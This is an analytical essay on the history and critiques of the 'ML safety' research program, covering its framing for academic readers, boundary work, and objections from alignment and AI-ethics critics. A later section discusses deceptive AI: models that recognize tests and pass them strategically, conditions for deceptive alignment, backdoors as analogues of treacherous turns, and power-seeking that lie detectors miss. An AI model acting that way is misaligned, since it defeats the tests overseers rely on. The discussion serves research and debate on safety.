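Nanda expected a field's returns to increase at first, because it is very hard to do research alone, and to diminish later. Since safety was tiny compared with the rest of machine learning, he did not think it obvious that any part of it had reached diminishing returns. He also suggested that alignment work might reduce existential risk only once it is fully mature, in which case researchers should put everything into the path most likely to work. On balance, he still agreed that a diverse portfolio was probably worthwhile for what researchers could learn from it.

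Woodside and Hendrycks have a better argument for diversifying than the one from finance. They say that many safety factors multiply, so neglecting one is like setting it to zero. Suppose a good outcome requires both a working safety method and a company willing to use it. If the field puts a share *x* of its effort into methods and the rest into persuading companies, and the chance of success in each equals the share it receives, the chance of both is

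*x*(1 − *x*).

This is 25% when the field divides its effort equally, and zero when it puts everything into either task. Nanda's objection does not apply here, because spreading the effort raises the average result itself. But the argument for spreading effort holds only where each part is useless without the other. It is therefore a good reason to fund safety culture along with technical research, but a much weaker reason to divide the technical researchers among rival approaches when any one of them would be enough.

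Judging whether returns have started to diminish also requires knowing how many people already work in an area, and researchers can disagree about that. Hendrycks and Woodside gave cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other, their highest score for neglectedness because few researchers worked on it. A reader pointed to nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning indexed by Google Scholar for 2020 alone and asked whether they contributed to the same goal, which would make cooperative AI a crowded field rather than a nearly empty one.

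### Other readers and later versions

The essay on complex systems drew some direct challenges. One reader accepted that researchers should study AI safety as a complex system but denied that reductionism fails for such systems. Epidemiologists, for example, model epidemics by running simple rules of infection step by step. The reader also noted that Woodside and Hendrycks had broken the research field into lists of separate factors. These lists do make it hard to see what complex-systems theory adds to ordinary good management, because most of the factors, such as budgets, deadlines and incentives, would occur to someone who had never heard of the theory.

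Another reader asked who would enforce a safety culture when a company that ignored it could get ahead. The reader also objected that engineers had developed systems theory for technologies that people could improve after a failure, whereas humanity might get only one try with a misaligned superintelligence. Woodside and Hendrycks address part of this in the fourth essay. They agree that nobody can undo extinction, but say that people can still lower its probability by degrees beforehand. This answers the claim that partial progress is worthless, but doesn't explain how a safety culture would help people learn to prevent a kind of accident they have never been able to investigate.

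A third reader wondered whether researchers had time to build the long track records that the essays recommend, and worried that established professors would use their positions to protect outdated ideas. These are real drawbacks of adopting the habits of academic ML, especially if advanced AI arrives soon.

The founders kept the complex-systems argument in their later work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the main sources of catastrophic risk into four categories. One is organizational risk, which covers accidents that human factors and complex systems make more likely.

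Hendrycks (2024) devotes a chapter of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* to complex systems. In its *Conclusion*, he calls AI safety a "wicked problem" rather than a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all, and says it will probably need continuing, coordinated work and adaptable strategies. He also warns in the chapter that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. By the founders' own reasoning, this warning applies to their attempts to change the research field, since a contest or a new benchmark is also an intervention in a complex system.

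## How the name and wording were fitted to academic readers

Woodside and Hendrycks wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety* for readers who already worried about existential risk. Hendrycks and his coauthors had written the 2021 paper for ML researchers, many of whom did not share that worry, and chose its wording to suit them. On one view, "ML safety" was therefore partly a label meant to win academic legitimacy for work on existential risk.

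This view conflates three things the founders may have done: giving the field a respectable name, leaving out alarming words, and picking problems because newcomers would like them. Hendrycks has openly said that they left out alarming words, and his remarks suggest that they also chose problems partly for their appeal. The evidence about the name is weaker.

### Boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, where jobs, grants and public trust depend on the distinction. He set aside philosophers' long search for a property that all sciences and only sciences have. He used "boundary work" to mean attributing selected characteristics to science in order to set it apart from something the speaker wants to exclude.

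One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured on science at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the country's prayers. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on facts when he competed with rivals like these. Many Britons also thought that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to scientific research, so he stressed pure theory when he competed with engineers.

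Science really is both practical and theoretical, so Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for stressing whichever side helped him in each dispute. On Gieryn's account, scientists tend to do this when they want to expand into other people's territory, shut out rivals or escape outside control. He expected specialties within science to do the same.

The founders' language counts as boundary work only if they used it to describe their field to people who can give it jobs, money or prestige, in a way that sets the field apart from a rival. Avoiding a word that puts readers off is not enough, since grant applicants commonly do that. A description that changed with the audience would be strong evidence of boundary work.

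The 2021 paper meets only part of this test. Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety as a kind of ML research, which places it inside an established discipline, and they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. But they do not criticize any rival. They list a 2016 agenda from the existential-risk tradition, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, as related work, and note only that it covers much the same topics as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

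The 2022 essays come closer, since in them Woodside and Hendrycks contrast their approach with the mathematical theorizing of older safety researchers. They presented ML safety to alignment researchers as a way to reduce existential risk that could employ far more people, whereas ML researchers had encountered it as ordinary machine learning applied to neglected problems. Both descriptions can be true, as Tyndall's were, but only if the ordinary research does reduce existential risk.

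### Hendrycks's account of the wording

Hendrycks summarized the 2021 paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, where he said its purpose was to make the case for safety to the broader ML community. In a comment for the newsletter, he explained that he and his coauthors avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks) so as not to alienate readers. They kept existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or wrote of a "permanent catastrophe". He thought research that mattered only for AGI was a "nonstarter" for most academics and many researchers in industry.

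Traces of a concern with existential risk remain in the paper's citations. The paper describes a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger as an extensive commentary on directions for safety research. The report's title, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, appears in the reference list. Where the paper warns that ML might help malicious users develop new weapons, it cites *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers inventions that would by default destroy civilization.

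In his comment, Hendrycks also explained how each of the paper's problems related to existential risk, whereas the paper itself had given ML researchers more familiar reasons for working on them.

| Problem | Reason in the 2021 paper | Reason Hendrycks gave alignment readers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors and other hidden functions | Models may "take unexpected turns" or have weaknesses that an attacker can control | Finding hidden functions helps avoid treacherous turns |
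| Honesty | Operators can oversee a model better if its statements match what it has learned | Honest models would avoid many treacherous turns |
| Clarifying values | People's values change as they face new questions, such as whether to infect volunteers for science | People could lock in bad values, or copy an ongoing moral catastrophe across the cosmos |
| Cyberdefense | Attackers could take control of ML systems or damage power grids | Powerful models could spread, which may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |
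| Institutional decisions | Better forecasts could prevent rash decisions and accidental escalation | Better decisions reduce the risk that people govern advanced AI badly |

The reasons in the middle column are true, and most of them would justify some research by themselves, but the authors also had others in mind. Hendrycks said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could reduce existential risks, including those from deceptive ML systems.

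An appendix to the paper has a table showing which risks each of the twelve problems reduces. Every problem has a tick for "future risks" and at least one for a near-term risk, so an ML researcher and an alignment researcher can work on the same problem for different reasons, without having to agree on which reason matters more. Gieryn found something similar in a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel. The panel separated basic research from technology when it argued against government controls on scientific communication, but blurred the distinction when it reminded legislators how much technology owes to science.

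Hendrycks wrote that he and his coauthors used systems theory to motivate inner optimization (the "mesa-optimization" of the 2022 essays) because they expected others to find that more convincing. The paper therefore presents the worry alongside Gall's rule about the parts of a system. They probably accepted both this argument and another, and picked the more persuasive one, though they misled their readers if they did not believe it. Woodside and Hendrycks used the same argument again in 2022 when writing for alignment researchers, many of whom already took inner optimization seriously.

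### The recruitment strategy

Hendrycks wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on safety. He argued that this could not happen while the main discussions stayed within effective altruism, a fairly small movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. He thought safety would require many small improvements from thousands of researchers, which a few people who cared about existential risk "with the purest intentions" could not supply.

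He planned to begin with risks that already exist. If ML researchers would not deal with those, he reasoned, they would be even less willing to deal with unfamiliar ones. He would try to win them over with interesting problems and the prestige of solving them, instead of philosophical arguments about alignment. He also told alignment researchers to stop excluding or sneering at people who studied topics such as adversarial examples, and accused the alignment community itself of "textbook territorialism", which in Gieryn's terms is boundary work.

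The strategy affected the agenda's contents as well as its vocabulary. Hendrycks wrote that agendas concerned only with AGI would not gain enough "market share" in time, and that the field needed problems that a community could gradually grow around. The paper also avoids a broad call for interpretability and asks for work on narrower problems such as honesty, which Hendrycks considered more tractable and more neglected. In the fifth essay, Hendrycks and Woodside write that getting models to give faithful outputs is "a very easy sell" to ML researchers.

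Appeal to academics can't have been the only test for what went into the agenda. It included building a machine that does moral philosophy, a problem the founders said nobody was working on. When Hendrycks asked well-informed researchers for comments, some thought parts of the alignment section were unimportant, while others thought the same parts were the most critical. He and his coauthors tried to include most directions, so some of the agenda's breadth may reflect disagreement among advisers rather than an effort to attract academics.

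When prestige or prizes draw researchers to a problem, it can be unclear whether their work counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simple definition on which a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A student who enters a contest on backdoors for the prize money does not have that aim, but the organizers do, so whether her project counts depends on whose aims matter. Her motive would presumably not matter to Hendrycks if she found a better detector.

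He does not explain in his comment why the paper uses "ML safety" instead of the older "AI safety". Its readers called their field machine learning, so the choice fits the strategy. The name is also accurate, since the paper is about machine learning. Showing that the founders made up the name to gain legitimacy would require better evidence, such as an early draft with another title.

### Ordinary tact or concealment

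On a charitable reading, the founders chose reasons that would appeal to their readers, as most people do when they write for an audience. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may talk about sleep and energy and leave out heart attacks, and the advice is still good. Better anomaly detectors are likewise worth having whether or not AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

The founders also explained their purpose publicly and early, which makes it unlikely that they were trying to hide it. Hendrycks's comment calls the fourth area "External Safety", its name before the revision of June 2022, which suggests he wrote the comment before then. In the fifth essay, he and Woodside wrote that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", and then discussed the problems again in terms of existential risk.

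Woodside and Hendrycks reported that many ML researchers rolled their eyes at talk of alignment or safety, and that some associated existential risk with sensational press stories. They feared that outreach which went too far would turn researchers against safety, and advised anyone who wanted credibility to contribute much more than they complained. Others in the movement were later asked about its mistakes in interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), and a common answer was that it had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. The interviewees reached no consensus, however, so this shows only that the worry was familiar.

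On the critical reading, the problem is that the recruits did not know the purpose. Hendrycks wanted to attract researchers "who do not post on internet forums", but the founders explained what they were doing on forums and in an alignment newsletter. An ML researcher who read only the paper would have had to find the phrase "permanent catastrophes" in an appendix and then guess how much it mattered to those who wrote it.

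Woodside and Hendrycks also wanted researchers and grantmakers who cared about existential risk to maintain the field and keep its research relevant, because people without that motive might drift toward other goals. A researcher could therefore join to make medical software more reliable without knowing the aim of the people who decided which directions to fund. Funders in other fields also steer research, but a scientist who takes money from a cancer charity knows the charity's purpose.

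How much this matters depends on what recruits knew, and many must have known a good deal by 2022. The last part of the ML Safety course covered existential risk, and the NeurIPS workshop offered prizes for explaining a paper's connection to it. The critical reading best fits people who saw only the 2021 paper or only the technical rules of a contest.

A survey of contest entrants could show whether leaving out the existential-risk aim affected who took part. If 90 of 100 entrants had known about the aim, and nearly all of the other 10 would have entered anyway, the omission would have been harmless. If only 20 had known, and half of the rest would have stayed away, the founders would have gained 40 entrants by not mentioning it. Grant records could show whether funders turned down good reliability research because it had nothing to do with catastrophe, and whether they told applicants that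 this was the reason. It would also help to know whether researchers who joined early left once the aim became public.

From what the founders published, the charitable reading is the better account of their intentions. The critics are right that the disclosure was lopsided, since the people with most reason to want it were the least likely to come across it. (Critics in AI ethics, who distrust the program for other reasons as well, can quote Hendrycks directly.)

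### From hints to a public warning

The reticence about existential risk did not last long. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika put "X-Risk" in the title of a paper for AI researchers and asked authors to fill in a questionnaire on the subject. The introduction to the Pragmatic AI Safety essays included a short biography, according to which Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce existential risk.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the Statement on AI Risk. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it was a single sentence that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta.

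Some signers came from reliability research. Ian Goodfellow had helped write the early papers on adversarial examples, and Dawn Song was a leading researcher in computer security. Song was already involved in ML safety when she signed, having advised Hendrycks during his doctorate and helped run the NeurIPS workshop.

In 2021 Hendrycks expected most academics to be put off by any mention of AGI. Less than two years later, some of the best-known academics in the field signed a warning about extinction. Opinion may have shifted, or he may have been too pessimistic. The signatures don't show which, because people who thought the warning absurd did not sign.

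In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it hoped to "open up discussion". The founders, who had worked around that difficulty in 2021, were now trying to remove it. Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*), a standard that would also apply to the ML researchers who read the 2021 paper.

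Even then, Hendrycks spoke differently to different audiences. Two days before the Statement, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had published a summary of his 2021 paper. The summary begins with AI systems becoming more capable and more "integrated into society", and introduces the four areas under the old name.

In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, an undated talk, Hendrycks is much blunter with technical researchers. He states the motive first, citing bioweapons, AI weapons that could become an existential danger, and a totalitarian regime that surveillance makes impossible to remove. He then asks what researchers like his listeners could do about them and gives the same advice as the 2021 agenda, which is to pursue several lines of research at once instead of searching for one complete solution.

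Hendrycks's 2024 textbook has "AI Safety, Ethics and Society" in its title, although the 2021 paper had left AI ethics research out of its scope. By then Hendrycks no longer needed systems theory as a polite way to introduce inner optimization. He still gave complex systems a chapter, which is one more sign that he believed the argument.

### What became of the name

CAIS now mostly uses "AI safety" when it addresses the public. In the press release for the Statement, it invited readers to learn more about "AI safety" and subscribe to a newsletter on it. In June 2026, the menu on its website had entries for "AI Risk" and the "AI Safety Newsletter" but none for ML safety, as seen on its page for Abdul's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (2023).

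The older name remains in use in technical material. After he became the Center's director, Hendrycks still offered academic audiences a talk called "ML Safety", whose abstract begins in almost the same words as the 2021 paper. CAIS also kept the name for its online course and technical newsletter.

The choice of name still depends on the audience, as one would expect of a label designed to please academics. But the name can no longer hide the concern with existential risk, because anyone who looks up the organization behind the course will soon find the Statement. It is now probably used mainly to show ML researchers that the material is technical.

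Researchers outside CAIS have kept parts of the 2021 scheme more often than the name "ML Safety". The literature review and the Singapore research agenda of 2025, which both deal with monitoring, have "AI Safety" in their titles. So does Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article.

In March 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* warned that "AI safety" was being stretched so far that it might lose its meaning. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Semafor that people should name the specific risk they mean, such as deepfakes, and guessed that they would soon "start using other adjectives". "AI security" would be an obvious alternative, but CAIS had not added it to its website menu by June 2026, and its course and newsletters kept the word "safety".

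## The objection from alignment researchers

A broad name can weaken a field even if it misleads nobody. ML safety could recruit thousands of people but add few to the work that alignment researchers care about most, and it could even draw some people away from that work. The Center for AI Safety valued a year of research on power aversion at 100 times a year of research on adversarial robustness. By that measure, if the program's popularity led one researcher to choose robustness over power aversion, 99 newcomers would have to work on robustness to make up for the loss.

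Hendrycks replied in the Alignment Newsletter that safety needs thousands of researchers and that agendas concerned only with AGI will not attract them. This answers the objection that the field should have stayed small, but less obviously the objections that companies would have done the extra work anyway or that the methods will fail when they matter most.

### What companies would fix anyway

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten fields by how much further work would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He had just co-written the report on existential safety that the 2021 paper cites. His post appeared ten months before that paper, so he was not judging the program, but several of the fields he rated became part of it. He scored each field out of 10 and called the scores "entirely subjective".

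| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what a person wants) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
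| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness shares the lowest score. Critch reasoned that a company can't sell an AI product that breaks whenever conditions change, so it will pay for robustness whether or not anyone there worries about extinction. He thought outside research would mostly help companies put more AI into use sooner. He also thought people in the field seldom reflected on how society works, and so didn't see the consequences of what they were helping to build.

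Critch's robustness score of 1 covers less of ML safety than it may seem to. His robustness field included detecting unfamiliar inputs, and he recommended Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline as a paper worth studying, but he did not rate research on adversarial examples or backdoors. His scores do not favor alignment over reliability either. Preference learning, a major part of alignment research, also got a 1, again largely because companies want products that understand their users. Anyone who cites the robustness score against ML safety has to explain why the same reasoning would not also count against much of alignment research.

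Paul Christiano questioned Critch's assumption that companies launch a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, which would mean that research changes the launch date but not the level. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together.

Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and each improves by one point a year. A company that launches when reliability reaches 5 will wait five years. If outside researchers add two points of reliability at the start, the company launches after three years with a product that is no more reliable. A company that launches when the two scores add up to 10 would also wait five years without help. With the two extra points, it launches after four years with a reliability of 6 instead of 5, so the research makes the product somewhat safer as well as bringing the launch forward.

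Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so heavily that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither man offered data, but their disagreement is factual, and someone could check whether products that adopted a new robustness method failed less often at launch or just reached customers earlier.

Rohin Shah, who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed with the low score, arguing from Critch's own premises. Critch believed that technical research helps mainly by showing that companies can meet a public demand, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the demand as impossible. Shah pointed out that such demands tend to be vague, such as a demand that AI systems be fair. Engineers would have to work out which behaviors count as fair, train a system toward them, and use robustness research to make it behave that way in unfamiliar situations. He expected this approach to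 work within a decade for some demands, such as one that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

Shah put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened. He did not put it higher mainly because he thought companies' incentives were already strong. He suspected that he and Critch might agree about this but disagree about whether governments and other institutions would cope with advanced AI by default, where Shah was much more optimistic. They seem to rank research fields differently because they have different forecasts of which risk is larger.

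The profit argument is strongest for failures that are common and easy to see. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. No company could sell it at a profit, so fixing it makes its release more likely. The same essay notes that a company may judge its own risk correctly and still go ahead, because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a failure would do $10 trillion of damage and wipe out a company worth $100 billion. A fix that lowers the chance of that failure by one in a thousand is worth $10 billion to the public but at most $100 million to the company. The 2021 agenda emphasizes rare, severe events, so profit is a poor guide for much of it.

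In the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* essay, Hendrycks and Woodside gave a different reply, using Tesla as an example. Tesla had an obvious commercial reason to make its driving software robust and petabytes of data to work with, but in 2022 it had still not succeeded. This shows that a motive and a lot of data may not be enough, but it doesn't show that academics would do better.

Hendrycks's call for thousands of researchers is more convincing when a safety method makes a product worse, as adversarial training did for image classifiers. Companies then have a financial reason to avoid the method until someone reduces the loss in performance, which a large research community might do.

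### Systems that recognize a test

Critch did see one important use for studying robustness. Suppose people delegate some task to AI systems a million times. To be just 55% sure that nothing disastrous happens in any of them, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one on average. He asked how anyone could know this after 1,000 safe trials in a controlled setting, when conditions keep changing.

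Christiano replied that robustness research is basically meant to answer this question. He added that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it during training. If those people are right, getting good behavior to carry over from training to deployment is a large part of the existential problem, and reliability researchers are already working on it.

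If an ordinary system fails 1% of the time, it will pass 300 random tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so an engineer who sees 300 passes can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But her inference assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A strategic system that recognizes tests and tries to pass them will pass all 300 regardless of how it will behave later, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind would give her no further evidence about that behavior.

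*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* lists three conditions for this kind of deception, taken from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The model must have a goal that persists while training changes its parameters, understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually, so that complying until then serves its goal. The reviewer could not see how poisoned training data, the usual way to plant a backdoor, related to these conditions. Woodside gave the founders' usual answer, that a backdoor is "perhaps similar to a treacherous turn" and that learning to detect backdoors might help with detecting treacherous turns.

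A backdoored image classifier meets none of the three conditions. A technique for finding hidden behavior might still carry over, but researchers would learn much less from planted backdoors about how a model comes to deceive people when no one has planted that behavior.

Hendrycks and Woodside list versions of this objection in their own essay. One is that adaptive, self-aware models could get around the honesty techniques of the time, and another is that researchers had been goading models into lying in contrived situations. The essay also raises the possibility that developers who keep only the powerful models that pass honesty tests might end up with models that tend to seek the upper hand without representing this tendency to themselves. A lie detector would miss the tendency because the models would not be lying.

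Hendrycks and Woodside had a better reply for adversarial examples. An image classifier may be a weak model, but its attacker is strong because it can use the network's gradients to find the most damaging changes. Attacks on text models were weaker in 2022, so they preferred images, which they thought showed more directly how to defend against powerful optimizers. This answers the complaint that research on weak models involves only weak opponents. But these attacks don't model an opponent that waits for an opportunity or behaves well while it is being observed.

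Recruiting thousands of researchers answers this objection only if a good number of them study strategic behavior. Whether methods developed on weaker models carry over to stronger ones is an empirical question, and in 2022 there was little direct evidence on it. People still had to decide how much effort to spend on methods with, say, a one in ten chance of carrying over, which depends on what else those researchers could usefully do. A specialist in image classifiers who has no other way to contribute gives up little by working on such methods, while someone already making progress on deception gives up a lot.

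### Easy problems under a broad label

Critch warned in 2020 against treating "AI safety" and "existential safety" as synonyms. He granted that the broader term could help build coalitions, but he thought existential safety deserved direct attention, without people confusing it with the safety of self-driving cars. Christiano strongly agreed that the two should have separate names.

A doctoral student who wants to work on ML safety needs a problem with data, an accepted metric and colleagues who can review the result. Hendrycks and Woodside described adversarial robustness and calibration as having "shovel-ready" problems. One paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while power aversion, which they rated just as important, had only a handful of researchers. The danger is that a student who chooses adversarial robustness can truthfully say she works on ML safety, when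 a narrower label might have led her to a harder problem. But adversarial robustness was crowded before the program began, so the label did not create that imbalance.

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* shows how a newcomer could miss the connection between the familiar techniques and the existential problem. The reviewer, an oil and gas engineer with no working experience in ML, wrote it about a month after the course opened in 2022, when several chapters were unfinished. He liked the course's systematic approach, but he could not tell how methods for image classifiers would work on much more powerful systems, and he doubted that training on rotated images would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed about the rotated images but thought such work could offer insight into what robustness requires in general.

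The reviewer also found the four areas hard to tell apart. He asked what is left for alignment to do if a model's goals carry over reliably to new conditions. One of his own examples, a simulated mouse, comes close to an answer. Researchers trained the mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still headed for the corner. It had kept its skill at mazes but used it to pursue the wrong goal. A commenter who liked the review said the course did not discuss this difference between robust capabilities and robust objectives, which is close to the difference between reliability research and alignment.

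The reviewer most wanted concrete accounts of how present ML systems could lead to a catastrophe and how each technique would help prevent it. The part on existential risk relied on fairly general arguments and the opinions of famous people. He asked for a clear statement of the problem, a framework with distinct parts, an explanation of how the techniques bear on alignment, and an assessment of which issues were most urgent.

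The commenter replied that the course served two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people who cared only about the technical content. Stressing existential risk might put off the technical audience, or suggest that they had to accept the arguments before they could work on the problems. The fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* essay covered the links to AGI and ranked the problems, and the commenter assumed that the creators had put this material in a separate forum post for a reason. The reviewer thought that, in that case, it might be better to drop the chapter on existential risk than to present the arguments so thinly. According to the last comment in the thread, Hendrycks planned to add fuller arguments soon.

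Giving different audiences different material is a sensible way to get more people to take a course. But it also meant that technical students were the least likely to read the essay that ranked the alternatives, even though they were the most likely to drift toward comfortable problems. One review can't show how many students this affected, but it does show that an attentive student could finish the course without learning which problems its creators considered most important.

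This objection reflects a disagreement about whether alignment has a single hard problem. The reviewer wrote that the course could buy time for others to solve "the hard problem" of alignment. Woodside objected to the phrase because he and the other creators believed there were many hard problems that people had to work on step by step. Hendrycks takes the same view in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*. Someone who believes in one central problem will see most of ML safety as a distraction from it. In the founders' view, a researcher who studies calibration instead of deception is working on a different part of the same job, though perhaps a less urgent one.

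Dilution can also mean either that a smaller share of the field studies power-seeking or that less work is done on it. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 2,000 while the number studying power-seeking rises from 20 to 40, their share falls from 20% to 2%, even though twice as many people are doing the work. The growth does harm only if it takes money, reviewers or able students away from research on power-seeking, and grant records and publications could show whether it did. The value of adding the other researchers depends on one's priorities. Despite his doubts about robustness, Critch thought that AI safety in general deserved attention as a cause that most people could support.

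The founders' answer is strongest against this last argument, since a field that recruits only people who accept the case for existential risk may stay too small to do much. However, they wanted to win over academics in particular, and safety research has since shifted away from universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in *Transformer*, reports that AI companies and nonprofits do a growing share of the research, with better resources than universities and at a faster pace. The article questions whether this shift is good, but the shift does weaken the case for choosing problems that appeal to academics, because companies can assign staff to unfashionable problems instead of having to attract researchers through courses and contests.

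## The objection from AI ethics and mainstream machine learning

Critics in AI ethics and mainstream machine learning suspect that research programs like ML safety are advocacy about existential risk presented as technical work. Alignment researchers had nearly the opposite worry, that ML safety would draw people away from existential risk.

A critic could argue that work on robustness and calibration made an idea about the distant future look like ordinary science. The critic could support much of this case with the founders' own words, such as the aim of promoting "safety and x-risk" in Oliver Zhang's hiring notice for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), or Hendrycks's remarks on leaving out terms that would alienate academics.

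Researchers in AI ethics think the systems already in use are powerful enough to do serious harm, and they ask who decided that a hypothetical harm should come first. The skeptics in machine learning mostly think present systems are too limited to threaten humanity. The two groups are not natural allies, since one of the harmful products that the ethicist Timnit Gebru criticizes came from Meta, where Yann LeCun, the best-known skeptic, was then chief AI scientist.

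### Gebru on effective altruism's money

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists her forthcoming book, which argues for technology that serves more than industry and government. Her WIRED essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), appeared two weeks after the FTX Future Fund's staff resigned. The fund was Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, and his cryptocurrency exchange had just collapsed.

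Gebru argues that wealthy donors came to believe that AGI was probably inevitable and might exterminate humanity, and so paid for attempts to build a benevolent version. OpenAI was one such attempt. Its GPT-3 set off a race to build larger models, and the race produced hateful text, disinformation and biased images. Companies also dropped safeguards to keep up. OpenAI, for example, lifted its restriction on sharing realistic generated faces after newer companies called such measures "paternalistic". Anthropic, another company founded in the name of safety, had raised $704 million, mostly from the same circle of donors. Gebru concludes that "research priorities follow the funding" and that people in marginalized groups are harmed as a result.

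Her example of a better approach is Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori, with a data license meant to ensure that Māori benefit first from their own data.

Gebru's criticism partly overlaps with the 2021 agenda, in which Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that competition rewards shortcuts. But Gebru thinks that people who talked about safety helped start the competition. She blames OpenAI most, and at least one coauthor of the agenda, John Schulman, worked there.

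Gebru also mentions an unnamed "AI safety" workshop at NeurIPS, sponsored by the FTX Future Fund and offering $100,000 in best-paper awards. The place, year and sum match the ML Safety workshop. According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, only half of that sum was for best papers. The other half was for explaining a paper's relevance to existential risk, which Gebru does not mention, though it would have supported her argument more than the details she gives.

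Some effective altruists treated the essay as an attack to manage. The person who reposted it on their forum proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. One reader called that a waste of time. Another thought Gebru was wrong to say that investors had captured safety research, but suggested the best answer was to work on the problems she raised, such as the exploitation of data labelers and the carbon emissions from training models.

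### Gebru and Torres on the origins of AGI

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes their claim that the values behind much of the push for AGI have roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes survived in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability.

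In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a recorded discussion with both of them, the acronym seems partly a convenience, because people like Nick Bostrom were connected to so many of the movements that listing every connection was unmanageable. His institute had also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the link with eugenics.

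Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. Shared offices and friends show that ideas could spread between movements, but they don't show that a person in one movement holds the beliefs of another. The history also has no bearing on whether a backdoor detector works, though it does bear on the founders' priorities. They gave their top importance score to work that would directly reduce *permanent* catastrophes, and someone who cares less about the far future might rank the same twelve problems quite differently.

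Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety procedures for those. Reliability researchers already do something close to this, so Gebru and Torres, who object to the attempt to build AGI, have no obvious reason to oppose tests of whether a medical classifier recognizes when a scan is unfamiliar. Jaiswal (2025) summarized their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

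### Lazar and Nelson on the technical approach

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raise an objection that applies more directly to ML safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, they call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a "sociotechnical approach" can limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach considers the risks from a technical system in the context of the larger social systems it belongs to.

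Suppose a hospital uses a model to identify patients who need early treatment. The model is well calibrated, resists tampering, flags unfamiliar cases and passes every reliability test. An insurer then buys the results and raises the premiums of everyone the model identified. No further work on the model would help those patients. They need a rule about who may use the results and somebody with the power to enforce it.

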